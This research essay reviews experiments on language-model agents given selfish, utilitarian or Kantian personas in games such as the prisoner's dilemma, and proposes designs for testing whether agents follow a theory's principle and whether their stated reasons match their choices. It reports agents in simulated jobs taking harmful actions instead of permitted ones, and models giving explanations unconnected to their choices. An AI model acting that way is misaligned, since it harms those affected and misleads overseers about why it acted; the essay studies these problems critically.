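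Knowing when the game ends doesn't always justify defecting from the start either. Against a program that plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds of the standard game, the best plan is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 32 points, compared with 14 for defecting throughout. The backward argument fails here because the program, unlike a perfectly rational opponent, returns cooperation.

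### Measuring over-defection

A defection rate can't show whether an agent defected too much, since defecting in every round is ideal against some opponents and terrible against others. A better measure compares what the agent earned with what it could have earned against the same opponent:

$$\text{payoff forgone} = \max_s \pi(s,o) - \pi(a,o).$$

Here o is the opponent's strategy, a is the agent's strategy, and s ranges over all the strategies the agent could have used. Over-defection is the payoff an agent forgoes by defecting when cooperating is the best reply to its opponent. An agent can also forgo payoff by cooperating too much.

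In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with no selfish persona, against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, and the researchers called it unforgiving. But continued defection was its best reply, because the program would have cooperated in the later rounds whatever GPT-4 did. When the prompt said that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in the third round, which looks more reasonable but lowered its own score.

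The measure uses hindsight. An agent has to find out how a new opponent responds, and it may lose a few points doing so. That small loss is not a mistake, but repeating an unprofitable move for ten rounds usually is.

### Selfish personas when the end is known

The largest experiment with selfish personas, reported in *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025), used three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The selfish personas were a cunning strategist, a shrewd businessperson and a calculating politician, all of whom put their own benefit first. Separate competitive personas included an athlete who wanted to win at any cost. Every prompt told the model that there would be six rounds and that the object was to earn as much money as possible. The payoffs were T=7, R=5, P=3 and S=0.

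Selfish agents cooperated in 41% of rounds on average and competitive agents in 34%. Control agents, whose prompts gave them a neutral role or none, cooperated in 56%. This order makes sense, because a competitive agent has even less reason to cooperate than a selfish one. Whether 41% was too little or too much depends on the partner. The partners were really four simple programs, so the best reply to each can be worked out exactly.

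| Partner | Always cooperate | Always defect | Best reply | Rounds of cooperation in best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, opening with cooperation | 30 | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat, opening with defection | 25 | 18 | 27 | 5 |

Averaged over the four partners, the best replies cooperate in 42% of rounds, almost exactly the selfish agents' rate. But the agents probably defected too much against some partners and too little against others. The newest of the three versions cooperated about equally with all four. The two older versions cooperated more with the partners that opened by cooperating, including the program that always cooperates, which they could have exploited without retaliation. An agent that cooperated at random in 41% of rounds would average about 24 points against the friendlier tit-for-tat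 program, 8 fewer than the best reply, and about 37 against the program that always cooperates, 5 fewer than the best reply.

Phelps and Russell replaced the theory with the stereotype in their own predictions. They first conjectured that selfish agents would sometimes cooperate to win a partner's trust and then exploit it, which is close to the best reply to tit-for-tat. But they tested the hypothesis that selfish agents would cooperate as little as possible with every partner. The newest version came closest to this prediction because it hardly responded to its partner, which is a fault in an egoist.

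Defection is harder to call a mistake when two selfish agents play each other. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the one-word personality "selfish" or "cooperative" and had them play ten rounds in five languages. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and a GPT-4 model. In the main version, each player lost 2 points per round if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. Pairs of selfish agents mostly defected, with little variation. The backward argument predicts this when the prompt gave the number of rounds. An agent whose partner will defect anyway also has nothing to gain by cooperating.

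### Selfish personas when the end is hidden

In half of their games, Buscemi and colleagues didn't tell the agents how many rounds they would play, but selfish pairs still defected. Each agent may again have been playing its best reply to the other, but each lost about 60 points over ten rounds, when both could have lost only 20 by cooperating.

A far-sighted egoist would at least have tried to escape mutual defection. If the other player is defecting, cooperating once adds 4 points to the agent's penalty, raising it from 6 to 10. If the other player responds and both then cooperate for nine rounds, the agent saves 36 points. In a game of that length, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in nine. An agent that doesn't know the length can't calculate this exactly, but it also can't reason backward from a known last round. Selfish pairs behaved the same way under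 both conditions, which suggests that they associated the word "selfish" with defection and didn't work out what would benefit them.

The same personas did badly in a second game, the Battle of the Sexes, where selfishness gives no reason to be uncooperative. Two players have to choose the same option to earn anything. One option gives 10 points to the first player and 7 to the second, and the other reverses these amounts. An egoist facing a partner who always chooses their own favourite should give in and take 7. Holding out for a round or two might earn more if the partner then yields, but a long standoff can't. Selfish agents matched each other's choices much less often and earned little. Since matching is in both players' interest, this is better evidence of caricature than any amount of defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

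Buscemi and colleagues also paired an agent playing Adolf Hitler with one playing Mahatma Gandhi. The Hitler agent always betrayed and the Gandhi agent always cooperated. Betraying an unconditional cooperator is the best reply, so we can't tell from this result whether the model was calculating its advantage or acting out an aggressive character.

### Selfish agents that cooperated too much

Other selfish agents gave away points and got nothing in return. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) through their public websites in late 2023 and early 2024. In their trust game, a sender and a receiver each start with 12 points. The sender transfers 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the receiver gets three times that amount, then returns as many points as they like. Each chatbot played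 both roles.

In a single round, a selfish receiver should return nothing, and a sender who expects this should transfer nothing. On average, the chatbots given selfish personas did the following.

| Chatbot | Share of points sent | Share of holdings returned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 7% |
| Bard | 49% | 17% |

A sender who transfers 4 points leaves the receiver with 24, so the sender breaks even only if the receiver returns about 17% of those points. Transfers of 8 and 12 points require returns of 22% and 25%. Claude's and ChatGPT-4's returns were too low to cover a transfer of any size, and Bard's could cover only the smallest. The selfish senders therefore trusted too much, and two of the three chatbots also returned points when they had no selfish reason to.

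Repeated play gives a receiver a reason to return points only if the sender responds. Ou and colleagues compared the chatbots with people who had played a similar six-round game. The human senders they classed as selfish transferred about 14 percentage points more of their endowment after a receiver returned 10 percentage points more. If this was a response to the larger return, the receiver gave up between 2.4 and 4.8 points and got back about 5 after tripling, so returning points benefited the receiver in every round but the last. Selfish ChatGPT-4 senders transferred only about 1 percentage point more, which gave the receiver 0.4 points. A selfish receiver should therefore have returned nothing to ChatGPT-4, yet ChatGPT-4's own selfish receivers returned 19% in the first round.

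Claude's selfish senders were erratic as well. They sent 66% of their points in the first round of the six-round game, where Claude's receivers returned nothing. In a version where a die roll could end the game after any round, they sent only 18%, slightly less than in the single-round game. This version lasts about four rounds on average, so a sender had somewhat less reason to send points than in the six-round game but much more than in the single-round game. No simple calculation of self-interest explains all three figures.

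In a more recent study, Leon and colleagues also found that selfish characters cooperated most of the time. They had small open models play 15 rounds of Split or Steal, with the standard payoffs, against a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini, and the players talked before each choice. The self-interested personas included a car salesman used to making more from a deal than his customers and a mechanic who distrusted smooth talkers. These personas stole more often than the kinder ones. Across all 20 personas, both players split in about 74% of rounds.

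This could be shrewd or naive, depending on the partner. If the partner played tit-for-tat, splitting every time would earn 45 points. Stealing in the last round would raise this to 47, provided the agent knew which round was last, while stealing throughout would earn only 19. If the partner always split regardless, stealing throughout would earn 75, which is 30 more than splitting every time. Leon and colleagues gave the partner no fixed rule for choosing, so it could have behaved either way. But an egoist could have tested the partner by stealing once and then splitting again, which would lose only 1 point in total against tit-for-tat. In most of their sessions, two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, never stole, which suggests a strong cooperative default more than a calculation that cooperating would earn more points.

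### What models do without a selfish prompt

The effect of a selfish persona depends on how selfishly the model already plays. GPT-3.5's control agents were fairly generous even though their prompt told them to earn as much as possible. Phelps and Russell also ran a dictator game, where one player divides some money and the other cannot respond. With no future rounds either, an egoist should give nothing. The control agents gave away 18% on average and the selfish agents 5%, so the selfish persona brought the agents closer to what an egoist should do.

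Some newer models defect almost every time even without a selfish persona. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models this way in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10. Some prompts fixed the number of rounds, and others gave the probability of another round. The table shows how often five of them cooperated. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

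| Model | One round | d=0 | d=0.5 | d=0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |

With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when d is at least about 0.54, and cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat when d is at least about 0.64. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 were therefore right, as egoists, to defect in a single round and at d=0. At d=0.75, defecting against an opponent who retaliates permanently would have given them an expected total of 205 points instead of 260. They would have lost no points by defecting against a player who always defects.

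*Corrupted by Reasoning* similarly reports that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, contributing little while others contribute more. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reasoned before answering, cooperated in about two-thirds of rounds when the prompt gave a continuation probability, so reasoning at length doesn't by itself make a model selfish. The cooperative models don't seem to be following their self-interest either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time when the continuation probability was zero (d=0), but only 37.5% of the time when the prompt said there was one round, although these are the same game. Moral wording can likewise change behaviour without changing the payoffs.

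All the selfish personas in these experiments describe selfish people, and none of the prompts states ethical egoism as a theory. Fine-tuning agents on a self-interested reward would avoid the popular image of such people, but it tests a different kind of agent. For a prompted agent, the most informative game depends on how the model plays by default. Telling o1 to be an egoist could hardly make it defect more in a single round, so a better test would be a long game against tit-for-tat at T=5, where an egoist should start cooperating. A model that cooperates by default should be tested against an opponent who cooperates unconditionally and is described that way in the prompt, since an egoist should exploit that opponent. Raising T to 7 against tit-for-tat would then show whether the agent can work out that alternating between cooperation and defection gives the highest payoff, since neither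 a cooperative default nor a stereotype of selfishness would lead it to alternate.

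## Taking the theory's name out of the prompt

A researcher could replace an agent's selfish persona with an instruction to finish the game with as many points as possible, without mentioning selfishness or egoism. If the word "selfish" makes agents defect too often, they should play better under this prompt. The same test applies to utilitarian and Kantian agents, and it is easy to run because only the prompt changes.

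The argument for the test has four premises:

1. The theory's name makes the model draw on the theory's popular image.
2. A statement of the principle without the name doesn't.
3. The statement is enough to work out the theory's verdict, and the model will work it out and act on it.
4. The popular image and the theory support different choices in the situation.

If all four premises are true, an agent given only the theory's principle should choose differently from an agent given only its name, and the first agent's choices should be closer to the theory's verdict. An experimenter can ensure the last premise holds by picking suitable situations. The other three are claims about how models behave, and the evidence for them is uneven.

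### Does the name trigger the stereotype?

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim about demographic groups. Five open models wrote self-descriptions as members of 15 groups. Some prompts used an explicit label, such as "a Hispanic woman", and others used only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". The explicit labels produced more stereotyped descriptions. When Google's Gemma 3 27B was given an explicit Hispanic label, 36.5% of its self-descriptions were in a language other than English, although the prompt was in English. When it was given a surname instead, all of them were in English.

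But when Lutz and colleagues presented the same explicit labels as answers in an interview, Gemma's figure again fell to zero, as did the figures for three of the other four models. The label therefore wasn't solely responsible, and the words "you are a" may cause some of the effect attributed to it.

Names of theories may also affect a model differently from names of groups. A large model's training text presumably includes Mill's *Utilitarianism* and a great deal of commentary on it, so the word "utilitarian" could make the model draw on the theory as well as the stereotype. In that case, removing the name might make the agent worse at reasoning from the theory.

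*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports that models are good at applying simple definitions given in a prompt. Its questions used invented words, and familiar words with new meanings, from the vocabularies of an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra rarely had trouble applying the definitions they were given, and definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%. A prompt that asks a model to add up everyone's well-being is perhaps not much harder to follow than such a definition, but one that asks it to decide whether everyone could act on a maxim certainly is.

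Models may also understand a principle without acting on it. Phelps and Russell told their control agents to earn as much money as possible, which is close to stating egoism's principle without naming the theory. Yet these agents played the dictator game less like egoists than the agents with selfish personas did.

### Crossing the name with the principle

Many prompts supply a theory's name and its principle together. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used five philosophical personas to find dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree. Its utilitarian prompt names Bentham's theory, states the greatest-happiness principle and tells the model not to use duties, virtues, relationships or contracts as primary reasons. This is fine for selecting dilemmas, but if the model chose badly, nobody could tell whether the name, the stated principle or the ban on other reasons caused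 it.

An experimenter can separate the name from the principle by running all four combinations.

| | No principle | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| **No name** | "Choose a plan." | "Choose the plan that produces the most well-being in total, counting everyone equally." |
| **Name** | "You are a utilitarian. Choose a plan." | "You are a utilitarian. Choose the plan that produces the most well-being in total, counting everyone equally." |

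The prompt with neither the theory's name nor its principle measures the model's default behaviour. Two further prompts help explain any effect of the name. One attaches an invented name to the principle: "You are a Velorian. Velorians choose the plan that produces the most well-being in total, counting everyone equally." The word "Velorian" has no reputation, so this prompt shows the effect of having any label at all.

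The other prompt attaches the wrong name, such as "Kantian", to the utilitarian principle. A model that reasons from the principle should ignore the name, while one that relies on the name should shift towards whatever it associates with Kantians. The result is harder to interpret because a capable model may notice the contradiction and assume that the experimenter made a mistake, so it helps to record how often the model objects.

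Each prompt should also come in several paraphrases, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. No published experiment appears to have used this whole design with ethical theories.

### An invented result

Suppose we run a model 100 times under each prompt, and each time it chooses one of the earlier plans for dividing aid between two towns: equal shares (its default), unequal shares (the utilitarian choice) or abandoning town A (the choice that fits the ruthless stereotype). The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model chose each plan.

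| Prompt | Equal shares | Unequal shares | Abandon town A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Name only | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Principle only | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Name and principle | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Invented name and principle | 10 | 84 | 6 |
| "Kantian" and utilitarian principle | 30 | 65 | 5 |

On its own, the principle raises the rate of utilitarian choices by 70 points, from 15% to 85%. The name on its own raises it by 15 points, to 30%. But adding the name to the principle lowers it by 25 points, from 85% to 60%. The interaction is the difference between the name's effect with the principle and its effect without it:

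$$(60-85) - (30-15) = -40.$$

Adding the name raised the rate by 15 points for an agent given no other guidance and lowered it by 25 points for one that already had the principle. Reporting only the average effect, (15 − 25)/2 = −5 points, would make the name seem hardly to matter. Some negative interactions arise because a percentage can't rise above 100, but that can't explain why adding the name lowered the rate.

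In the last column, the name "utilitarian" raises the rate of abandoning town A by 35 points when the prompt leaves out the principle and by 25 points when it states it, so stating the principle removes only 10 points of the stereotype's influence. The invented name has almost no effect, so the effect comes from the word "utilitarian" rather than from having a label. The word "Kantian" moves the agent towards equal shares, so this model is responding to what each name suggests.

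Other results would have counted against the argument. If the name alone had led to the utilitarian plan in 85% of runs, it would have been enough to evoke the theory, at least in this situation. If the principle alone had often led the agent to abandon town A, the stereotype would have persisted without the name. And if the agent had still chosen equal shares when given the principle alone, the experimenter would have had to check whether it had failed to do the sums or had done them and ignored the answer.

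### Dilemma answers compared with a theory's name

Yuan and colleagues come closest to comparing a named theory with an unnamed version of it. Before the political test, some of their prompts gave the 12 models answers to six dilemmas without naming a theory, while others only named the theory that the model endorsed or rejected. Each shift below is the score under endorsement minus the score under rejection, averaged over the models. A positive shift is towards the economic right or authoritarianism.

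| Theory | Prompt | Economic shift | Social shift | Agreement on direction | Average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Dilemma answers | 2.35 | 1.95 | 0.75 | 3.67 |
| Utilitarianism | Name | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 3.31 |
| Deontology | Dilemma answers | −1.49 | −0.68 | 0.36 | 3.07 |
| Deontology | Name | −2.15 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 4.01 |

To measure agreement, Yuan and colleagues turn each model's shift into an arrow of length 1 and take the length of the average arrow. The result is 1 if all arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out. Twelve arrows pointing in random directions would score about 0.26 on average, so a score of 0.22 means the models didn't agree on what endorsing "utilitarianism" implies for politics.

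The name moved the average model almost as far as the dilemma answers did, so it wasn't simply a weaker prompt. The dilemma answers moved 11 of the 12 models to the economic right and none to the left, whereas with the name, only two more models moved right than left. If the word "utilitarian" triggers a stereotype with political content, the stereotype apparently differs from model to model.

For deontology, prompting with the theory's name produced slightly more agreement than prompting with the dilemma answers. But random arrows would score 0.44 or more about one time in ten, so neither prompt gives much evidence of agreement, and the social shift even changed direction. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deontology leaves models more room for interpretation because it relies on many rules instead of one aim. Their dilemmas may also represent the theory badly. In one, the deontological choice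 is to pay terrorists a ransom for ten hostages, which Kant's test doesn't obviously require. When GPT-4o rated how well the models' brief reasons reflected the assigned theory, the average was 2.1 out of 5 for deontology and 3.3 for utilitarianism.

The dilemma answers give examples and leave the model to infer the principle, so they are not a principle-only prompt either. The utilitarian examples include throwing ten people off an overcrowded lifeboat and torturing a kidnapping suspect, but none is about giving away one's money or a kidney. A model that generalised from them would learn about instrumental harm and very little about impartial beneficence, so even without the theory's name, the prompt leans towards the ruthless stereotype.

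Yuan and colleagues also replaced the dilemmas with six items from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, three about beneficence and three about harm, including the one in favour of political oppression. The average shift became 1.05 on the economic axis and 4.01 on the social axis, with an agreement of 0.79. Although neither the dilemmas nor the scale items name the theory, their average results are 2.4 points apart on the political map, further than the 1.4 points between the results for the dilemmas and the name.

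The researchers also asked a hundred native English speakers from Britain and the United States the same moral and political questions, and compared groups of 30. People who accepted most of the utilitarian choices scored 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points closer to authoritarian than people who didn't. Those who accepted most of the deontological choices scored 1.34 points further left and 1.52 points more libertarian. The models given dilemma answers moved in the same directions, so these associations aren't unique to the models.

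The models' economic shift for utilitarianism was three times the human difference. But the models' prompts endorsed or rejected all six choices, while the people only had to accept more than half of them. One would expect this stronger contrast to produce a larger shift, so the gap may not be exaggeration.

The study can't show whether any of these models caricatured utilitarianism, because the political test has no established set of utilitarian answers. A utilitarian would decide whether the rich pay too much tax by looking at what the taxes do. Another question is whether abstract art is really art, and utilitarianism has no bearing on that. The study also had no prompt that included a principle or combined the theory's name with the dilemma answers, so it can't separate their effects as the crossed design would.

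### A nameless prompt that carries the stereotype

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated jobs in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. They measured how often an agent ended its task with a harmful action instead of a permitted one. In some runs they added a short ethical instruction to the prompt.

| Instruction | Main experiment | Earlier run with stricter feedback |
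|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Utilitarian | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Deontological | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Virtue | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The study covers ten models, but these rates appear to come from only one, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, because the appendix says the earlier run used "the same model" and names it. Qwen3-235B chose the harmful action in 86.4% of runs in the ten-model comparison, but its rate here with no ethical instruction is 70.3%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

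The instructions in the main experiment don't name any theory, but they still contain stereotypes. The utilitarian one combines the goal of the greatest net benefit with "flexibility in rule enforcement", so the experiment is weak evidence that utilitarian reasoning itself makes agents dangerous. The deontological one requires strict compliance with established rules, policies and procedures, whatever the outcome, whereas a Kantian would first ask whether the rules pass the test of universal law. The virtue instruction lists loyalty, reliability and obedience but leaves out justice and practical wisdom, which are central to Aristotle's account.

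The rest of the prompt makes the utilitarian result even harder to interpret. The prompt told the agent, with or without an ethical instruction, to satisfy one party's interests unconditionally, if necessary through "workarounds in rule enforcement". A utilitarian couldn't accept that goal, because everyone else's interests count too. The utilitarian instruction uses almost the same phrase about rules, so the agent may have taken it as further permission to work around them for that one party. An experimenter could check this by deleting the words about flexibility and keeping the request to maximise everyone's welfare.

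In the earlier run, the environment blocked harmful actions as soon as the agent tried them, and the utilitarian instruction lowered the harmful-action rate by 23 points instead of raising it by 28. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent weighing good and bad consequences favours following the rules when it meets firm resistance and finds excuses for breaking them when it doesn't. This is plausible, since a blocked action benefits no one.

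The rates also vary for reasons that the study doesn't identify. Both experiments tested strict and moderate feedback without an ethical instruction, under nominally the same settings. The harmful-action rate under strict feedback was 64.1% in the main experiment and 79.7% in the earlier one. Under moderate feedback it was 70.3% and 90.8%. These unexplained gaps of 16 and 21 points are larger than the 5-point reduction from the deontological instruction in the main experiment, so that reduction is no evidence that rule-based ethics protects against harm. The utilitarian instruction's effects are only slightly larger than these gaps.

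### Recognition, length and wording

Even a carefully written principle may not hide the theory. "The most well-being in total, counting everyone equally" is practically a definition of utilitarianism, and a model that recognises it may draw on the same associations as it would with the name. The experimenter can measure how often the model recognises the theory by asking it, in separate conversations, which theory the text expresses. If it always answers correctly, similar behaviour under the name and the principle would not rule out that the model is acting out a stereotype in both cases.

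Another check is to use a principle that has no familiar stereotype. For example, the experimenter could tell the agent to count each point in town B twice. Equal shares are then worth 18 points, unequal shares 25 and abandoning town A 26, so the rule favors abandoning town A. An agent that follows the rule is working from the text of its prompt. If it does the sums correctly but still refuses to abandon the town, a strong default against harm is probably overriding the instruction, and it might also override a utilitarian principle.

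Expert definitions are a good source of wording, but deleting the theory's name from them may not be enough to remove the stereotype. The appendix of *MoReBench* introduces act utilitarianism by contrasting it with approaches that rely on fixed moral rules. This contrast is accurate, but it might encourage an agent to break rules when the theory gives it no reason to. In the appendix's account of Kantian ethics, it is wrong to act on a principle that one can't consistently decide everyone should act on. This definition would work well in a prompt that doesn't name the theory, because it states the test without mentioning obedience.

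A principle is also longer than a name, and longer prompts can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight models played the dictator game with an empty system prompt, three very short ones and four longer ones based on those of commercial chatbots. The short prompts made little difference for most models. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and so did Grok's. Claude's long prompt had little effect, so length can't be the whole explanation.

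If a dollar is worth the same to both players, a utilitarian has no preference between the splits in this game, because the total never changes. A generous agent could still easily be mistaken for a utilitarian one. If a researcher replaces the word "utilitarian" with a paragraph about the theory and the agent starts giving more away, the cause may be the paragraph's content, length or tone. To check, the researcher can add an unrelated paragraph of similar length to the prompts that lack the principle.

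Small changes of wording can matter as well. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away far more when the prompt expressed the amount in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin". To limit such effects, they wrote ten neutral versions of the task and ran each ten times. This is much better than running one version 100 times. Suppose a model follows the theory in 50% of runs on average, but its rate varies between equally accurate wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With w wordings and 100 runs in total, the standard error of the estimated rate is

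$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{w} + \frac{0.5^2 - 0.15^2}{100}},$$

which is about 16 points for one wording and 7 points for ten. If the rates in the invented result varied this much and each prompt had only one wording, the fall from 85% to 60% would be barely larger than its standard error of about 22 points. With ten wordings of each prompt, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the same fall would be fairly good evidence that the name had made the agent worse.

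## Whether the reasons agents give match the choices they make

An agent told to be a utilitarian can make the choice that utilitarianism requires for a reason that has nothing to do with the theory. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 7, a utilitarian and an egoist should both defect against a player who has already cooperated. Someone who saw only the move couldn't tell the two apart, but the agent's explanation might help. The move and the explanation can each fit the theory or not, so there are four possible combinations.

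| Case | Move | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| The theory's choice for the theory's reason | defects | "Defecting gives the two of us 7 points instead of 6." |
| The theory's choice for another reason | defects | "Defecting gives me 7 points instead of 3." |
| The theory's vocabulary with another choice | cooperates | "Cooperating serves the greatest good." |
| Neither | cooperates | "They trusted me, so it's only fair." |

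Researchers who recorded only the agents' moves would attribute utilitarian reasoning to the agent that wants 7 points for itself, while those who recorded only vocabulary would attribute it to the agent that says it cooperates for the greatest good.

That last agent's move does follow from its stated reason, but the reason is mistaken because it ignores the totals. An experimenter therefore needs to check both whether the stated reason applies the theory correctly and whether the move follows from that reason. Moves don't always follow even from very simple reasons. In three examples from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model moving around a grid correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked and went that way anyway.

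The prompt can also make the stated reasons useless as evidence of why a model chose its answer. Lee and colleagues required their philosophical personas to answer yes or no and then justify the answer "using only your assigned framework". A utilitarian persona therefore had to write a utilitarian justification even if it had not used utilitarian reasoning to reach its answer.

### Explanations written after the choice

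A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the answer format puts the choice first, the explanation can't influence the choice. A plausible way to continue the text is then to argue for that choice, whatever produced it. Reasoning models work through the problem before they answer, but the explanation they then give may not repeat that work.

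*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasons models gave before choosing with those they gave after, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. The models were not assigned an ethical theory. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into eight consequentialist and eight deontological types, and its labels agreed well with human ones.

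| | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons | 53% | 62% |
| Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

When the models chose first, they talked more about outcomes but saved fewer people. Compared with the kinds of reasons a model gave after choosing, the kinds it gave beforehand also better predicted how often it saved the larger group. Reasons written beforehand therefore seem to be the better guide to a model's choices. But reasoning first changed what the models chose, so the two sets of reasons don't explain the same choices. The predictions also compare whole models, so they don't show that a particular reason led to a particular choice.

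Reasons that an agent gives before it chooses can influence the choice, but they don't necessarily do so. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and affects what follows. It tests for that effect by inserting altered reasoning and looking for a change. An experimenter could do the same to a utilitarian agent by inserting a wrong total into its calculation. If the agent makes the same move and doesn't correct the error, the calculation probably didn't affect its choice.

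### Scoring reasons against choices

To score a set of explanations, the experimenter deletes the move and any sentence that announces it. Coders who know the rules of the game, but not what the agent did or which prompt it received, then decide whether the remaining text supports cooperating, defecting or neither. They aren't told the move because a coder who knew that the agent had defected would tend to find an argument for defecting in an ambiguous explanation. The experimenter then compares the coders' judgments with the agent's moves.

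Searching a model's reasoning for phrases is a poor substitute for having coders identify its decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and used software to pick out the decision from phrases such as "should raise". By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to contradict its own decision 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0%. When the models had to state their decision on a separate line, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the apparent contradictions arose because the models mentioned several moves in passing and the software picked the wrong one.

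However, a separate decision line only shows whether the agent makes the move it announces. Coders still have to judge whether that move follows from the agent's reasons.

The comparison also needs a correction for chance. Suppose an agent's reasons favour cooperating in 90 of 100 rounds, and it cooperates in 90. Even if its reasons and moves had nothing to do with each other, they would be expected to agree in

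$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

of the rounds. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved. If the observed agreement is 86%, then

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The full results show why 86% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds.

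| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons favour cooperating** | 83 | 7 |
| **Reasons favour defecting** | 7 | 3 |

In the ten rounds where the agent argued for defecting, it defected only three times. Chance would produce three or more such matches about 6% of the time. The experimenter can get much better evidence by choosing situations in which the theory favours each move about equally often. If the reasons and the moves were both evenly divided, 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

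Kappa can also measure how well two coders agree, and their level of agreement limits how much anyone can conclude from their scores. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), two annotators coded the values expressed in models' advice. They reached a kappa of 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 when they also recorded whether the advice was for or against each one. The automated judge that did most of the coding reached only about 0.62 against human annotators.

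### Reasons and choices under a named theory

Of the studies discussed here, only Ding and colleagues' trolley experiment both gave models a named theory and compared their explanations with their choices. It used nine ethical framings and one neutral one, with 378 answers for each. The researchers flagged contradictions by hand, such as when a model answered yes to pulling the lever and then argued against it.

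The last column below adds a rough correction for chance. The paper doesn't report how often the explanations favoured pulling the lever, so the correction assumes they did so as often as the models pulled it.

| Framing | Lever pulled | Contradictions | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 66% | 8% | 0.82 |
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% | 0.83 |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% | 0.84 |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% | 0.83 |
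| Deontology | 63% | 14% | 0.70 |

Before the correction, utilitarian and virtue framings seem to make models more consistent than the neutral prompt. Most of that advantage disappears after the correction, because models that nearly always pull the lever have fewer chances to contradict themselves, but the deontological framing still stands out.

Ding and colleagues' explanation is that the deontological answers often cited a rule against harming innocents, but the models switched to weighing consequences when the stakes were high. That would be a clear example of models using one theory's vocabulary while choosing by another. However, Ding and colleagues describe the utilitarian prompt in their appendix as a one-sentence slogan and the deontological one as a list of rules. A list gives a model more to contradict, so the difference may come from the prompts rather than from how well models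 understand the two theories.

The answer format also put the choice before the explanation, so a low contradiction rate mainly shows that models can defend a choice they have already made, not that they chose correctly.

### Reasons and choices without a named theory

Other experiments compare what agents write with what they do, but don't assign the agents an ethical theory. They show how far a model's words and choices can diverge, which is only indirect evidence of whether a model reasons from a theory it's assigned.

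Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* that agents' choices changed while the vocabulary of their reasoning stayed almost the same. They ran 108 sessions of a public goods game with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each group had ten players, including zero, one or two programs that always contributed everything. The other players' contributions fell over ten rounds without these programs and rose with two of them. Yet the agents' reasoning contained 1.75 words about cooperation per 100 characters in both conditions, and words about trust rose only from 0.21 to 0.22.

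Counting moral words would not have revealed the change in behaviour, but blind coders could at least have distinguished "cooperation pays" from "cooperation is too risky".

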